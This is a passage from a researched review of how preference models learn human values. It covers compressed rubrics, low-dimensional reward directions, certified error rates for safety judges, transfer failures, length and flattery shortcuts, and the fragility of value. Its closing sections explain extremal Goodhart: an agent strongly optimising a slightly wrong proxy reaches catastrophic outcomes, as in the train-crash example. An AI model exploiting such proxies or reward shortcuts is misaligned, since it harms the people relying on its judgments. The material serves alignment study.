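Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, draw a much bolder conclusion about compression. For each preference pair, a language model proposes grading criteria, checks whether a judge using them picks the preferred answer, and revises them up to ten times if it doesn't. The method then selects a varied set R of criteria by maximising the *coding rate*

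$$\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}E^{\top}E\right),$$

where each column of E is a list of numbers representing the meaning of one criterion, and ε sets how much detail the code may lose. A criterion that nearly repeats another adds little. After 70 pairs, new criteria had stopped raising the rate. About 60 remained, which Xie and colleagues arranged under five headings.

Xie and colleagues tested the criteria on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for preference models. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 74.4% without the criteria and 80.9% with them. A preference model that the company Skywork built from Qwen3-8B using 26 million pairs scored 78.2%. Xie and colleagues describe this as a 370,000-fold reduction in data and conclude that "alignment signals are highly compressible".

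The criteria achieve less than this comparison suggests. Qwen3-8B gets 74.4% with no preference pairs at all, so the criteria add 6.5 points. A handwritten prompt from another benchmark gets 78.9%. Another Skywork model, built from Llama 3.1, gets 86.5%, well above anything the criteria achieve with Qwen3-8B. Averaged over four benchmarks, the 60 criteria score 84.6% and the Inverse Constitutional AI method scores 84.5%.

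Two further results suggest that the criteria mainly remind the judge of standards it already has. With a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, criteria picked at random from the pool raise the RewardBench 2 score from 75.6% to 79.1%, and the carefully selected ones raise it to 82.3%, so about half the gain comes from having any criteria from the pool. The source of the labels also makes little difference, since Qwen3-8B averages 84.6% with labels from people and 84.4% with labels from GPT-4. The stopping point at 70 pairs is also weak evidence that 60 criteria capture everything people care about, because it shows only that new criteria had begun to resemble the old ones in meaning.

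A constitution can be even shorter. In 2023, Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models generalised well from it, though more detailed constitutions still gave better control over particular harms. The principle takes perhaps 50 bits, and the model has to supply everything else, including what is best for humanity.

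Anthropic later went the other way. *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, replaced a list of standalone principles mainly with explanations of why Claude models should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. An explanation takes more bits than the bare principle, but a model can apply the reason to cases that nobody listed. Like de Font-Reaulx's method of inferring one value from others, this approach encodes the source of many verdicts instead of the verdicts.

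### Compression into a few dimensions

A typical preference model turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), and scores the answer with a weighted sum, w·φ(x, y). For a fixed φ, a set of preferences is then a direction w in a space of d dimensions. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for the directions that matter most, using 550,000 preference pairs. For each pair they computed

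$$z = \phi(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi(x, y_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which z varies most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as the weights of a separate preference model.

The first direction does about as well as weights trained in the usual way. On RewardBench, an earlier version of the benchmark, it scores 73.5% with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 86.9% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the trained weights score 73.3% and 86.2%. Later directions are more specialised. With Gemma, for example, the tenth direction gets 96% of comparisons about humour right, while the trained weights get 69%. Most of the best directions come before the 40th, out of 2,048 for Gemma.

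However, the method hardly uses the labels to find these directions. It works from the average of $zz^{\top}$, and swapping the chosen and rejected answers changes z to −z, which leaves $zz^{\top}$ the same. Apart from a step that centres the data, the directions would be identical if people had preferred the rejected answers. The directions describe how answers differ in the network's features. Both networks were already preference models, and their training had presumably arranged the features so that good and bad answers lay far apart. The result is good evidence that a trained network represents preferences compactly, but much weaker evidence about the preferences themselves.

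Luo and colleagues also used the directions to adapt a model to a particular taste. For each of five categories, such as humour or scientific rigour, they used five labelled pairs to weight 100 directions. This raised Gemma's average accuracy from 71% to 90%. Five labels carry at most five bits, although the category can also be inferred from the text of the pairs. Weighting 100 random directions in the same way gave 85% accuracy, so most of the improvement came from reweighting the network's features, and less from finding the right directions.

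Other researchers apply the same idea to individual people. In *LoRe* (2025), everybody shares B basic reward functions, and person i has only a set of weights:

$$r_i(x, y) = \sum_{b=1}^{B} w_{ib}\,R_b(x, y).$$

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates a new user's weights by logistic regression and chooses the pair whose answer is most uncertain as the next question. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) reports that a few dozen ranked pairs are enough to adapt a model to somebody who wasn't in the training data. Since each answer carries at most one bit, the personal part of the model contains at most a few dozen bits about that person. This is far below the 800 bits suggested earlier for one person's differences from another, but it covers only tastes in chatbot answers, and only as accurately as the model predicts them.

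The shared functions usually have no names. *From Weights to Words* (2026) tries to name them by having language models condense the reasons for people's choices into K dimensions, each with a name, a summary, and a low and a high end. A reason contains far more information than a yes or no, so this method could also work with fewer answers from people.

### Four directions in a small model

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, looked for preferences inside a network by comparing two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one only pretrained and one tuned to follow instructions. For 80 preference pairs, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's internal activity into the pretrained model, one layer at a time. The measure was how much this increased

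$$\log p(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x),$$

the pretrained model's leaning towards the answer people preferred. The middle layers had the largest effect. Copying only four directions of the activity in one of these layers gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for all of it.

This result is hard to interpret because Chaudhury describes the four directions as containing about 15% of the variation in the activity, but the accompanying table gives 98.6%. If the table is right, the four directions contain nearly all the variation, so it is unsurprising that they have nearly all the effect. The experiment also covers only one pair of small models. Even if the finding holds up, the tuned model still has to compute the right values along those four directions for every new text, and the experiment doesn't measure how many bits that computation takes.

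### Why one direction doesn't describe goodness

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites results from Luo and colleagues and from Chaudhury as evidence that a few dimensions capture most of human preference.

The objection from the elephant example applies to these results too. A direction can stand for "good" without describing it, because the meaning is in the rest of the network.

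One can make the point with any value function V, even one that needs an enormous lookup table. Build a network that computes V and puts the answer in a single neuron. Preferences now vary along exactly one dimension of that network, however long the description of V is. For a preference model r = w·φ,

$$K(r \mid \phi) \le K(w) + c \qquad \text{but only} \qquad K(r) \le K(w) + K(\phi) + c.$$

Counting directions reveals something about w and nothing about φ, where most of the bits are likely to be.

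A commenter suggested counting the weights that the goodness direction activates, but this might not settle how many bits it takes to describe goodness. Those weights link goodness to other concepts, such as harm or honesty, whose meanings depend on further weights, so it isn't obvious where to stop counting. The post's author replied that the description of each dimension can be long, but not arbitrarily long. That is true because the whole network is finite, but the description could still be gigabytes long.

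Low-dimensional preference models are still encouraging for developers who start with a pretrained model, since the pretrained model already has the features that these preference models use. They are also compatible with Yudkowsky's thesis that values are complex.

### An untested prediction

According to the post, if values have about ten dimensions, the accuracy graph should have an elbow at around 150 comparisons. Nobody appears to have tested this directly.

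The closest evidence, from Luo and colleagues, shows how hard the test would be to interpret. On RewardBench, their method's accuracy levels off after about 15 comparisons. At the post's rate of 15 comparisons per dimension, that would mean preferences had one dimension. Yet accuracy keeps improving until the model uses about 100 directions, which suggests many more than ten. Accuracy probably levels off early because the method weights each direction by that direction's own errors instead of fitting the 100 weights together. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* also plots accuracy against the number of answers, but its model starts with reward functions already learned from other people.

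A fair test would include several hundred varied questions for each person about what they value, not just which chatbot answer they like. It would also need several learning methods, because an elbow that moved with the method would be weak evidence about the people.

### From compressed adapters to guaranteed error rates

Compression can also provide a guarantee about how well a model generalises. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, study models that label a chatbot's response as safe or unsafe, which is a narrower task than predicting preferences in general. They start with models that can already do this, such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, and train a small adapter on labelled cases from a particular data set. They round the adapter's numbers coarsely and compress them into a file of |h| bits. The frozen base model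 doesn't count towards |h|, so |h| is an upper bound on the description length of the new judge given the old one.

PAC-Bayes theory extends the Occam bound to judges that make some mistakes on their training data. Let $\hat{R}$ be the judge's error rate on the n labelled cases and R its error rate on new cases from the same source. With probability at least 1 − β,

$$\text{kl}(\hat{R} \,\|\, R) \le \frac{\ell \ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta}}{n}, \qquad \text{kl}(a \,\|\, b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

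where ℓ is |h| plus a few bits that state the file's length. The guaranteed error rate, or *certificate*, is the largest R that satisfies the inequality. Lamb and colleagues compute it in an equivalent form, with β = 0.05.

Suppose that ℓ is 100 bits and the judge gets 17% of its training cases wrong. The certified upper bound on its error rate is then 37% with 792 training cases and 17.9% with 300,000. The gap between the bound and the training error depends largely on the number of bits per labelled case, so an adapter has to be tiny if labels are scarce.

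Lamb and colleagues get their adapters that small by modifying a method that Morris and colleagues used to improve a model's maths with 13 numbers. In the smallest version, each layer of the network gets one trainable number, rounded to 2 bits, and all the layers share one scale. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers, so its adapter takes 64 bits for the numbers and 16 for the scale, a total of 80 bits, or ten bytes. Storing a separate scale for each layer would have brought the total to 576 bits. Ordinary adapters trained on the largest data set take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits.

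These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard:

| Data set | Labelled cases | Ordinary adapter, measured error | Tiny adapter, measured error | Tiny adapter, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

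The certified error rate for every ordinary adapter is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The tiny adapters' measured error rates are two to six percentage points higher in this table, but on BeaverTails their certified rate is within one point of the measured one. The increase in error can be much larger, as with the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard on Aegis, where the error rate rises from 11.8% to 28.2%.

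The best amount of rounding depends on the amount of data, as did the choice between crude and detailed moral rules in the two-part code. On average, 2 bits per number give the best certificates on the two small data sets, while 4 bits do better on the two large ones because the extra length matters less and the coarser rounding causes more mistakes.

A developer who only wanted a guarantee could get one more simply by testing the judge on labelled cases held back from training. If an ordinary adapter got 10% of 200 such cases wrong, a standard inequality would guarantee an error rate below about 19% with 95% confidence, which is much better than the 36% for Egida. Lamb and colleagues point out that this uses up labels that could have gone into training and doesn't explain why a judge generalises. Their own results help explain this by showing that, across five models from 0.6 to 8 billion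 parameters, the certificate depends more on the length of the adapter than on the size of the underlying model.

The guarantee also requires that the base model never trained on the labelled cases, since it could otherwise have stored their answers without those bits being counted. It covers only new cases that come from the same source as the labelled ones. That source may include attempts to trick the chatbot, as Egida does, but developers have to compute a new certificate if they change the chatbot, its instructions or the kind of prompts it receives. The certificate also doesn't correct systematic mistakes in the labels, and a judge that repeated them would get a lower certified error rate.

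## How well preference models judge cases unlike their training data

Where Lamb and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply, researchers have to test a preference model to find out how well it judges, and several groups did so in 2025 and 2026. A learner that has missed part of a long specification of human values should do worse on cases its training data didn't cover. But a poor score can have other causes, most of them unrelated to the specification's length.

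### Learning from comparisons

A preference model learns from preference pairs by giving each answer a score r. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would choose A over B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot to check a job application. Answer A points out two spelling mistakes, while answer B praises the application and misses them. Partway through training, the preference model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. Because the difference is 1, the model predicts a 73% probability that the rater will choose A. The loss for the pair is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

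Training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. If the rater chose A, training raises the score r(A) and lowers r(B) in proportion to 0.27, the probability the model gave B. Once r(A) exceeds r(B) by 4, that probability is below 0.02, and the model learns little more from the pair.

Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it to bits. Given the model, encoding a choice of A takes 0.45 bits and encoding a choice of B takes 1.89 bits. The average loss therefore corresponds to the length of the exceptions in a two-part code. With a model that has learned nothing, each label takes one bit.

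The formula uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so comparisons can't teach the model how good an answer is in absolute terms. The formula also can't distinguish a mild preference shared by all raters from a strong disagreement between two groups. If 70% of raters choose A, the best-fitting difference is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in both cases.

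### Harder questions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original RewardBench, which leading models had nearly mastered, with a new set of 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In most parts of the test, the model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original, which has two answers per prompt.

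Some of that drop comes from the format. A model that prefers the right answer to any one wrong answer 95% of the time would prefer it to all three wrong answers only 86% of the time, if its mistakes were independent. Mistakes usually aren't independent, so the format's real effect is smaller, but the 20-point drop still overstates how much harder the new questions are.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Skywork model scored 86.5% on this benchmark. Scores were similar a year later. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for a 27-billion-parameter judge that looks up grading criteria and runs checks as needed, and 86.0% when the judge also gets material specific to each question.

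The Skywork model's mistakes are concentrated in a few areas:

| Part of RewardBench 2 | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | spot off-topic answers | 99.2% |
| Safety | judge whether to comply or refuse | 97.3% |
| Factuality | spot false statements | 87.9% |
| Ties | treat equally good answers alike | 83.9% |
| Maths | find the correct solution | 83.1% |
| Precise instructions | check rules such as "answer without the letter u" | 67.8% |

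Maths and precise instructions account for about three-fifths of the shortfall. A one-line program can check whether an answer contains the letter u, so failures like this are very weak evidence about how complex human values are. A different kind of judge can avoid many of these failures. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports that a language model with learned grading criteria scored 81.9% on precise instructions, compared with 64.1% for a Skywork model, although it did much worse on safety.

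JudgeBench tests models on pairs of answers to difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The original RewardBench also uses pairs, which makes scores on the two easier to compare. Liu and colleagues' best model drops from 97.8% on RewardBench to 83.4% on JudgeBench. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores 74.8% on JudgeBench with brief reasoning and 86.2% with long reasoning. Longer reasoning gives it no new information about what people prefer, so the extra mistakes it made with brief reasoning were mostly failures to work out which answer was correct.

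Judging what an AI has done on a computer is also hard. In *OSReward* (2026), the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time, and the worst judges scored about twenty points lower. Whether the AI completed the task is again mostly a question of fact.

### New data sets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured transfer between collections of preference data that are supposed to be about the same thing. They used three collections on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, with models that learned from each collection's original labels:

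| Test cases | Accuracy after training on the same collection (%) | Accuracy after training on another (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.34 | 71.26 (UltraFeedback) | 8.08 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.64 | 60.98 (HelpSteer3) | 11.66 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.54 | 64.88 (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 7.66 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.28 | 96.48 (RAIL) | −7.20 |

Models need to be compared on the same test cases because some collections are harder than others. A model trained on HelpSteer3 scores 79.34% on HelpSteer3's own test cases and 60.98% on Anthropic Helpful. Nearly 7 points of that drop of over 18 occur because Anthropic Helpful is harder even for a model trained on it. Across all the pairings and two families of models, training on a different collection from the one tested lowered scores by an average of 5.22 points.

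In the last row, the model trained on RAIL judged PKU-SafeRLHF's test cases better than the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF did, even though RAIL has fewer than 8,000 training pairs and PKU-SafeRLHF has almost 27,000. Le and colleagues point out that the collections differ in prompts, answer style, instructions to raters and the preferences themselves, all at the same time. So a drop of 12 points could mean that the model learned too narrow an idea of helpfulness, or that the two sets of raters wanted different things.

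Other results suggest that much of what preference models learn is quite general. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models on votes from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A model trained only on the mathematics forum predicted the choices of Chatbot Arena's users as well as one trained on all the forums (62.9% against 62.8%). On RewardBench it scored 83.3%, about a point below the model trained on all the forums. Neither score is high, but people who vote on mathematics answers evidently reward some of the same qualities as Chatbot Arena's users. Given a pretrained model, the description of those shared qualities may be fairly short.

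### New languages and people

Changing the language of the prompts can lower a preference model's accuracy only slightly, at least when it compares answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which translating the prompts lowered a model's accuracy from 72.3% to 70.3%. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered it further, to 65.7%.

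Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found that AI judges can score the same answer much higher in one language than in another, a larger problem that comparing two answers in the same language can hide. They gave eight judges professional translations of the same prompts and answers in 23 languages. On safety questions, one Skywork model chose the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when every answer had to reach the same minimum score, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. For example, the worse answer to a prompt about why free speech leads to hate speech accepted the premise. It scored −4.51 in English and was rejected, but its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

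The Bradley-Terry formula makes this kind of error possible. Adding a constant to every score in one language wouldn't change any comparison between two answers in that language, so the training data can't correct such a shift. But the formula isn't the whole explanation, because language models that follow instructions to rate answers from 1 to 5 show a similar bias. Both kinds of judge tend to give higher scores in languages with less text on the web. Zhou and colleagues find that judges also give higher scores when they are less certain, but this accounts for only part of the difference.

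Performance can vary far more when models judge whether an answer reads as though a native speaker wrote it. In *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 language varieties, a small trained model chose correctly for 82.1% of pairs in Turkish but only 37.9% in Bengali. Training it on English alone made its overall performance worse than the baseline. By contrast, *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges trained in English, Spanish or Basque also improved in the other two languages, though training in the language being tested still worked better.

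None of this measures transfer between cultures very well. Zhou and colleagues' translated test cases keep their original labels, so a model can get a perfect score in Hindi without learning what Hindi speakers would prefer. A proper test would need people in each culture to judge the same answers, and a way to separate the model's errors from real differences of opinion.

Benchmarks of individual tastes come somewhat closer to testing models on unfamiliar cases. *RMGAP* (2026) tests 24 models on sets of answers written in different styles to suit different preferences, and the best model gets 70% of pairs right. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), where the better answer depends on the user, no model exceeds 76% accuracy in any subject area. Models given no information about the user still beat chance on this benchmark, apparently because people's tastes overlap. Their remaining errors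 don't necessarily show a failure to learn human values, because the models lack that information.

### Separating the causes of error

A preference model can go wrong because its raters disagreed, it had too few examples, it learned a shortcut, or its data lacked a distinction that mattered. Disagreement limits how many of the raters' own labels any model can match. If there were too few examples, more of the same kind will help. A shortcut causes errors mainly where it conflicts with the right answer, and can push accuracy there below 50%. If the data lacked a distinction, adding a few examples that contain it can help more than adding millions of others.

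If human values had a long description, the effect would look like a lasting shortage of examples. Even after researchers had dealt with disagreement, shortcuts and missing distinctions, accuracy would keep rising slowly with more and cleaner data.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) analysed data sets in which several people judged the same answers. In MultiPref, people took opposite sides on 46% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, 43% of answers received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. The MultiPref figure can be used to estimate a rough limit on a model's accuracy. If four people judge each pair and each has the same chance of giving the more common verdict, opposite verdicts on 46% of pairs imply that this chance is about 86%. No model could then match more than about 86% of individual labels.

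Much of this disagreement is systematic, since the judgments on 37% of the MultiPref pairs fell into separate clusters. People also agree far more on some questions than others. On harmlessness, raters were fully consistent in 87% of cases. Averaging more labels would remove random errors, but where two groups consistently disagree, it would hide the difference behind a score that describes neither group.

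Raters also make mistakes that better guidance and tools can prevent. Liu and colleagues started with a model that averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding data that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. When the checkers also had search engines, AI assistants and guidelines for each case, the average rose to 74.2.

Noisy labels seem to matter less than which cases a model learns from. Le and colleagues replaced a larger model's original training labels with those of a smaller model, which was right on 69% to 89% of cases from its own collection. On average, this lowered the larger model's accuracy on other collections by 1.15 points, compared with the 5.22 points lost by training on a different collection from the one tested.

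**Too little data.** Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs, and tracked their loss on three kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Effect of more data |
|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting planted errors and answers that sound good but miss the point | loss falls as a power law at every model size |
| Objective: questions with a correct answer | loss falls consistently for the largest model, on a few tests for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
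| Subjective: predicting the choices of people or of GPT-4 | loss soon levels off, and sometimes rises |

Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same proportion. The objective results show that data isn't always enough, because a small model may be unable to learn from it.

The models probably hadn't reached the limit set by disagreement among raters, even though their subjective results were flat. Wang and colleagues' largest model predicted at most 69% of the choices in a test based on Chatbot Arena, even after further training on other preference data, whereas Liu and colleagues' much smaller model got 79.8% on a version of the same test. Scoring methods differed slightly, but that is unlikely to account for eleven points. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models' preferences diverged from the raters'. As training went on, the models scored long, heavily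 formatted answers less highly, while many of the test's raters still liked them. Adjusting for style let the largest model beat the middle one, but more data still didn't help.

Cleaning the data helps. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources did not improve their starting model. After people and language models had checked the pairs, adding more of them consistently improved it. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open model, which was nearly nine times as large. Liu and colleagues also improved the model with pairs they had discarded, by swapping the preferred and rejected answers, so what looked like a shortage of information was often wrong labels.

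The RM-Bench benchmark tests whether a preference model can ignore style. The correct answer is more elaborate than the wrong one in the easy version and less elaborate in the hard version. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on an older Skywork data set scored 87.6% on the easy version and 42.4% on the hard one. Random labels or a lack of data would pull both scores towards 50%, so a score below 50% on the hard version means that the model favoured the more elaborate answer even when it was wrong.

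Wang and colleagues found that a model relied less on the shortcut of favoring longer answers as it trained on more data. Very early in training, it was right in 82% of cases where people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% of cases where they had preferred the shorter one. Its accuracy when people preferred the longer answer then stayed about the same, while its accuracy when they preferred the shorter one rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. Better data can largely remove the problem. Liu and colleagues' best model scores 97.6% on the easy version of RM-Bench and 93.5% on the hard one.

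A preference model's reliance on answer length can also be mistaken for a failure to transfer. In Le and colleagues' three helpfulness collections, the preferred answer is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs. In the harmlessness collections, it is the longer one in only 34% to 43%, presumably because refusals are short. A model that learned from the helpfulness collections to prefer longer answers would do badly on the harmlessness collections, regardless of what it had learned about harm.

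Flattery is harder to detect than length. In the job application example, anyone can check the spelling, so a rater who prefers the flattering answer is clearly mistaken. When the question is whether someone's poem is moving, raters who enjoy praise may reward it in both the training and test data, so the test won't reveal the error.

*VERA* (2026) adapted AI judges using public judgments and chatbot preferences, with no training aimed at safety. The 8-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 fell from 81.4% to 50.4%, while its average over the subjects tested fell by less than two points. Training on data that didn't require these safety distinctions weakened the judge's existing ability to make them. This differs somewhat from the missing clause about consciousness, which a learner never acquires, but in both cases the training data don't reward getting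 the distinction right.

### What slow improvement would mean

The power law in Wang and colleagues' adversarial tests is the sort of pattern a long description could produce. Imagine a specification made of many separate clauses, where clause i decides a fraction $p_i$ of all cases. A learner that sees random cases needs roughly $1/p_i$ of them before it meets one that teaches it the clause. After n cases, the remaining error is therefore about

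$$\sum_{i:\,p_i < 1/n} p_i.$$

If $p_i$ is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of clauses learned grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, and some clauses always remain unlearned.

However, the adversarial tests are about false statements and irrelevant answers, so the long list behind them may be a list of ways to be wrong, which would be long even if human values were simple. A long list of human values should show up in the subjective tests, but there more data produced hardly any improvement, rather than a slow one. The contrast with Liu and colleagues' model suggests that poor labels and conflicting tastes were largely responsible.

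A cleaner experiment would use questions on which careful raters agree, balance the answers for length and style, and test only distinctions that appear in the training data. It would then measure how accuracy changes with the number of training examples. If even a strong pretrained model improved only slowly, that would be evidence for a long conditional description, K(V|θ). Existing studies control for one or two of these factors at a time.

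### Moral judgments

Most preference data are about the quality of chatbot answers, which is only loosely connected with right and wrong. For *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021; journal version 2025), researchers at the Allen Institute for AI instead trained a model on people's moral judgments. They combined existing collections of these judgments into the Commonsense Norm Bank. The model, Delphi, gives a moral verdict on any situation a user describes. Delphi judged, for instance, that helping a friend is good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. That distinction requires more than a list of good and bad words, because a new detail reverses the verdict, as in the particularists' examples.

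*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) questions whether judgments from crowd workers could ever be diverse enough for such a model, and whether a model can cover many moral perspectives while giving a single verdict. Both objections concern whose values V represents, so they would apply even if Delphi predicted its own raters perfectly. A test that used new situations but the same kind of rater couldn't answer them, though it can show that people's verdicts follow a pattern that a model can learn. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argued that there is such a pattern, based on how people learn moral words.

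### Learning with human-like concepts

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether an AI learns values more easily if it judges the similarity of actions as people do. They collected people's ratings of actions described in text, and asked both people and several language models how similar the actions were. An AI agent then repeatedly chose an action and received a reward based on the human rating. The more closely the agent's similarity judgments matched people's, the better it generalised and the more safely it explored. They found this for moral judgments and for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

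A hypothetical example shows why this should reduce the data needed. Suppose 1,000 actions fall into 20 groups, and people judge all the actions in a group alike. An agent that recognises the groups could learn every verdict from about 20 ratings. An agent that grouped actions by their wording might put "shooting a film" with "shooting a man", and would have to learn many verdicts separately. It would also try more harmful actions while learning, because in this set-up an agent finds out that an action is bad by choosing it.

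The ratings are the same for both agents, but they have a shorter description given the first agent's concepts. This advantage depends on similar cases getting similar verdicts, which they don't always do. A single detail, such as consent, can reverse a verdict, so a learner needs a sense of similarity that already gives such details a lot of weight.

Le and colleagues suspected that training a preference model on one collection of preferences damages useful concepts from pretraining, so they added a penalty for moving the model's internal activity away from that of the original pretrained model. Training on a weaker model's labels lowered performance on unfamiliar collections by an average of 1.15 points without the penalty and 0.23 points with it. A light penalty worked better than a heavy one, which left the model too little freedom to learn the new task.

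This compares a model with its earlier self, not with people, so it supports Wynn and colleagues' explanation only if pretraining had already produced fairly human-like concepts. Keeping those concepts also doesn't guarantee that a model will judge cases from another dataset well. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with the penalty got only 56.8% of the Anthropic Helpful cases right, while the smaller model that had supplied its labels got 59.4%. Training the larger model directly on HelpSteer3's original labels gave 58.4%, so most of the difficulty came from the mismatch between the two datasets.

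## What small errors in learned values cost under strong optimisation

Accuracy on test cases and the error that the Occam bound limits are both averages. But a system that acts on learned values searches for the option with the highest score rather than picking one at random, and an option can score highest because it is good or because the learned values overrate it.

Suppose a preference model overrates one plan in 1,000 and scores each of those above any good plan. A system that carries out the highest-scoring of ten random plans will choose an overrated one about 1% of the time. With the same error rate, that rises to 63% when the system chooses from 1,000 plans, and with 10,000 it is almost certain.

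### The fragility argument

Yudkowsky's best-known example of the fragility of value, from 2009, is boredom. A mind with almost the whole specification of human values, but without the dislike of repetition, might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. He doesn't expect an AI to develop boredom by itself, because an efficient agent explores only until further searching is no longer worthwhile, then repeats the best thing it has found. One reply is that minds competing in a changing world have to keep learning, so something like boredom would survive. Yudkowsky claims that any one of several such losses would be fatal, but he doesn't claim this of every loss.

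The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's objection that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. Each one deletes a whole value. Yudkowsky's claim about the 1,000-byte specification is broader because it covers many kinds of small change.

Carlsmith thinks the closest thing to a formal argument for this is *extremal Goodhart*, a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Two value functions may agree closely over a limited range of options, but a powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the agreement may break down. If it does, the option that scores highest on the wrong function is, on average, no better by the right one than a random arrangement of matter. Scott Alexander gives the example of utilitarians and religious believers, who both approve of giving to charity. Taken to extremes,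 utilitarianism might lead to a universe filled with rats on heroin, and the religious view to everyone singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

As Carlsmith says, the argument is incomplete until somebody explains when and why the agreement breaks down.

### When a catastrophic proxy exists

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves theorems about the effects of small errors in learned values under strong optimisation. In its model, people give each state x of the world a value f(x). Training gives an agent its own value function g, and researchers deploy the agent if g passes some test of similarity to f. Any g that passes is called a *proxy* for f.

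An *optimiser* takes g, a starting distribution p over states and an amount of power k, and returns a new distribution over states, $\Omega_k(g,p)$. For bounded value functions, it has to meet three conditions:

- At k = 0, the distribution is still p.
- The expected value of g never falls as k rises.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of a state whose score is close to the maximum of g approaches 1.

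One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which for a finite set of states gives

$$\Omega_k(g,p)(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{k g(x)}}{\sum_{y} p(y)\,e^{k g(y)}}.$$

A value function g is *η-catastrophic* if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(g,p)}[f(x)] \le \eta,$$

where η is below the best value the world allows. It is simply *catastrophic* if η is the worst value in the world. This is a demanding definition, since a g that ruins the world under some optimisers but not others doesn't count.

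Cross and colleagues illustrate it with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains:

| State | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three states out of four. Applying the Boltzmann formula to this table, with all four states equally likely at the start, gives the effect of more power:

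| Power k | Expected human value when optimising human values | Expected human value when optimising the agent's values | Chance of a crash with the agent's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.00 | over 99.9% |

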